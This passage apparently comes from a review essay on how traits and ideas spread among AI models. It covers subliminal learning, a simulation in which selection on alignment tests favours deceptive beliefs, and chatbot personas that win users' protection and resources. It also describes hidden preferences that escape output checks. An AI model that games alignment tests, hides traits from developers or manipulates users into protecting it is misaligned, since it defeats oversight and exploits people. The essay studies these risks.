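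Copying alone doesn't seem to make traits stronger. Vo and colleagues cite a similar study in which seven traits mostly weakened or held steady over repeated training. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. Hidden preferences may not transfer well between different kinds of model either, since *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found weaker transfer across models.

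### Models that only look aligned

Developers also choose between whole models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a training run to the development of one organism. It argues that selection happens among families of models, as developers abandon some models and copy others, modify them or train successors on their output.

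Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates a population of AI models. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers, one for how well it does on an alignment test and one for its true value to the world. A deceptive belief does well on the test but has negative value. Models with better test scores leave more descendants, which inherit their beliefs, while true value has no effect on how many descendants a model leaves. In some versions, random new beliefs replace a few of the inherited ones.

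If $\rho$ is the correlation between test score and true value, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

Deceptive beliefs, which score well on the test but have low true value, initially make up 25 per cent of beliefs if test score and true value are unrelated, and about 10 per cent if their correlation, $\rho$, is 0.8. In the simplest version of the model, with $\rho$ at zero, the share rose to 35 per cent by the end because selection removed beliefs that did badly on the test and kept deceptive ones. With a perfect correlation, there were no deceptive beliefs.

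Deceptive beliefs came to dominate when they were common at the start and the test did not distinguish them from good ones. In one version, Eicher drew beliefs from a good group and a deceptive group with the same average test score, and from a neutral group that scored lower. When half the initial beliefs came from the deceptive group, 55 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. When 30 per cent did, the final models' average true value was about zero. When 10 per cent did, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32 per cent. Part of that increase may come from how deceptive beliefs were counted, since some beliefs in the neutral group also have slightly negative value and pass the test.

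Stronger selection had little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs until Eicher allowed new beliefs to appear. Strong selection then raised the average test score from about 0.70 to 0.96, while average true value stayed slightly below zero. Making evaluators better at recognising true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining better evaluators with tests aimed at common deceptive beliefs, while allowing new beliefs to appear, reduced the share by about 9 points with no clear loss in scores.

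The simulation shows how a population could come to look better than it is, but it is not evidence that this has happened in any real population. It represents beliefs as independent pairs of numbers, with no reasoning to connect them. Developers also consider cost and usefulness when they choose a model, and they can examine it in ways that no fixed test captures. The process resembles dog breeding more than the spread of a religion, because developers set the criterion, even if they set it badly.

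### Personas that users spread

Prompts shared between users are a more promising place to look for ideas that spread by their own appeal, because one post can lead to thousands of copies or none. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit describes chatbot personas, including "spiral personas", that claim to be conscious, form emotional bonds with users or make users want to protect them. They often talk about partnership between humans and AI and offer grand theories of history. Kulveit argues that selection favours such personas wherever nobody moderates them, because they spread by convincing people that the personas deserve moral consideration. He says that some GPT-4o personas have already persuaded people to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights.

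A persona like this would spread as a celibate order does, if each user who adopts it recruits more than one other. But Kulveit offers an argument, with no count of users. A rival explanation is that the same model tends to produce the same sort of character in any long, emotional conversation. Similar personas could then appear among thousands of users who had never seen one another's prompts, much as bloodletting appeared independently in many societies. To test these explanations, researchers could collect dated posts and check whether small quirks of wording pass from one user to the next, and whether versions that claim consciousness are copied more than versions that don't.

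Companies push the other way, because they want assistants to seem harmless and often tell them to deny being conscious. A persona could do well in one setting and disappear in another, depending on how closely the company monitors each.

### Ideas that no longer need people

These personas still need human users. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) argues that culture has stayed tolerable for people partly because it depends on them. Recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes often spread because they benefited those who adopted them. Harmful practices spread too, but competition between groups tended to remove the worst of them.

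If AI systems begin to write, pass on and choose between ideas themselves, the spread of an idea may depend more on other qualities, such as how easily an AI can understand or transmit it. An ideology that ruined its human followers could then survive because AIs would still carry it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up the search for persuasive ideas, which would give people less time to learn to resist them.

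The protection Kulveit and colleagues describe was never strong. The witch persecutions went on for centuries, and competition between groups is usually slow. Still, an idea could do only so much harm before it lost its followers, and AI would remove that limit only if AI systems could keep running without human support. At present people build the data centres and pay for the electricity. Kulveit and colleagues expect this dependence to shrink as AI replaces human labour, so their argument about culture relies on their argument about the economy.

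AI could also slow cultural change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which assistants that stick closely to their users' past values can keep those users from adapting when circumstances change.

### Can developers undo the changes?

Developers have more control over their models than an abbot had over his novices. They can filter training text, add new human writing, return to an earlier version of a model, or withdraw a model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a training penalty can suppress traits that would otherwise pass to the student model, though the student then learns the intended material somewhat less well. Companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent Sydney-like behaviour.

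If drift takes many generations to do harm, developers also have many opportunities to stop it, at least for now. Cultural selection on violins, for example, took centuries. The longest chains described here have 50 retellings or 12 rounds of training, and most use small or outdated models.

But they have to notice a change before they can correct it. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students did not mention owls in any of 180 answers. A measure of the models' internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction on every question. When the researchers added the students' own shift to the original model, it mentioned owls in 19 per cent of its answers, even without the system prompt. A developer who looked only at the students' answers could have concluded that the preference had gone. The researchers knew what to look for, and a fondness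 for owls is harmless, so it is unclear how often a dangerous trait could go unnoticed in the same way.

Developers also control only the models they run. Anyone can download an open model such as Qwen and train it on whatever they like. If a company replaces a model because users have drawn out a troubling persona, the users' prompts and conversations stay online, and people can try them on the new model.
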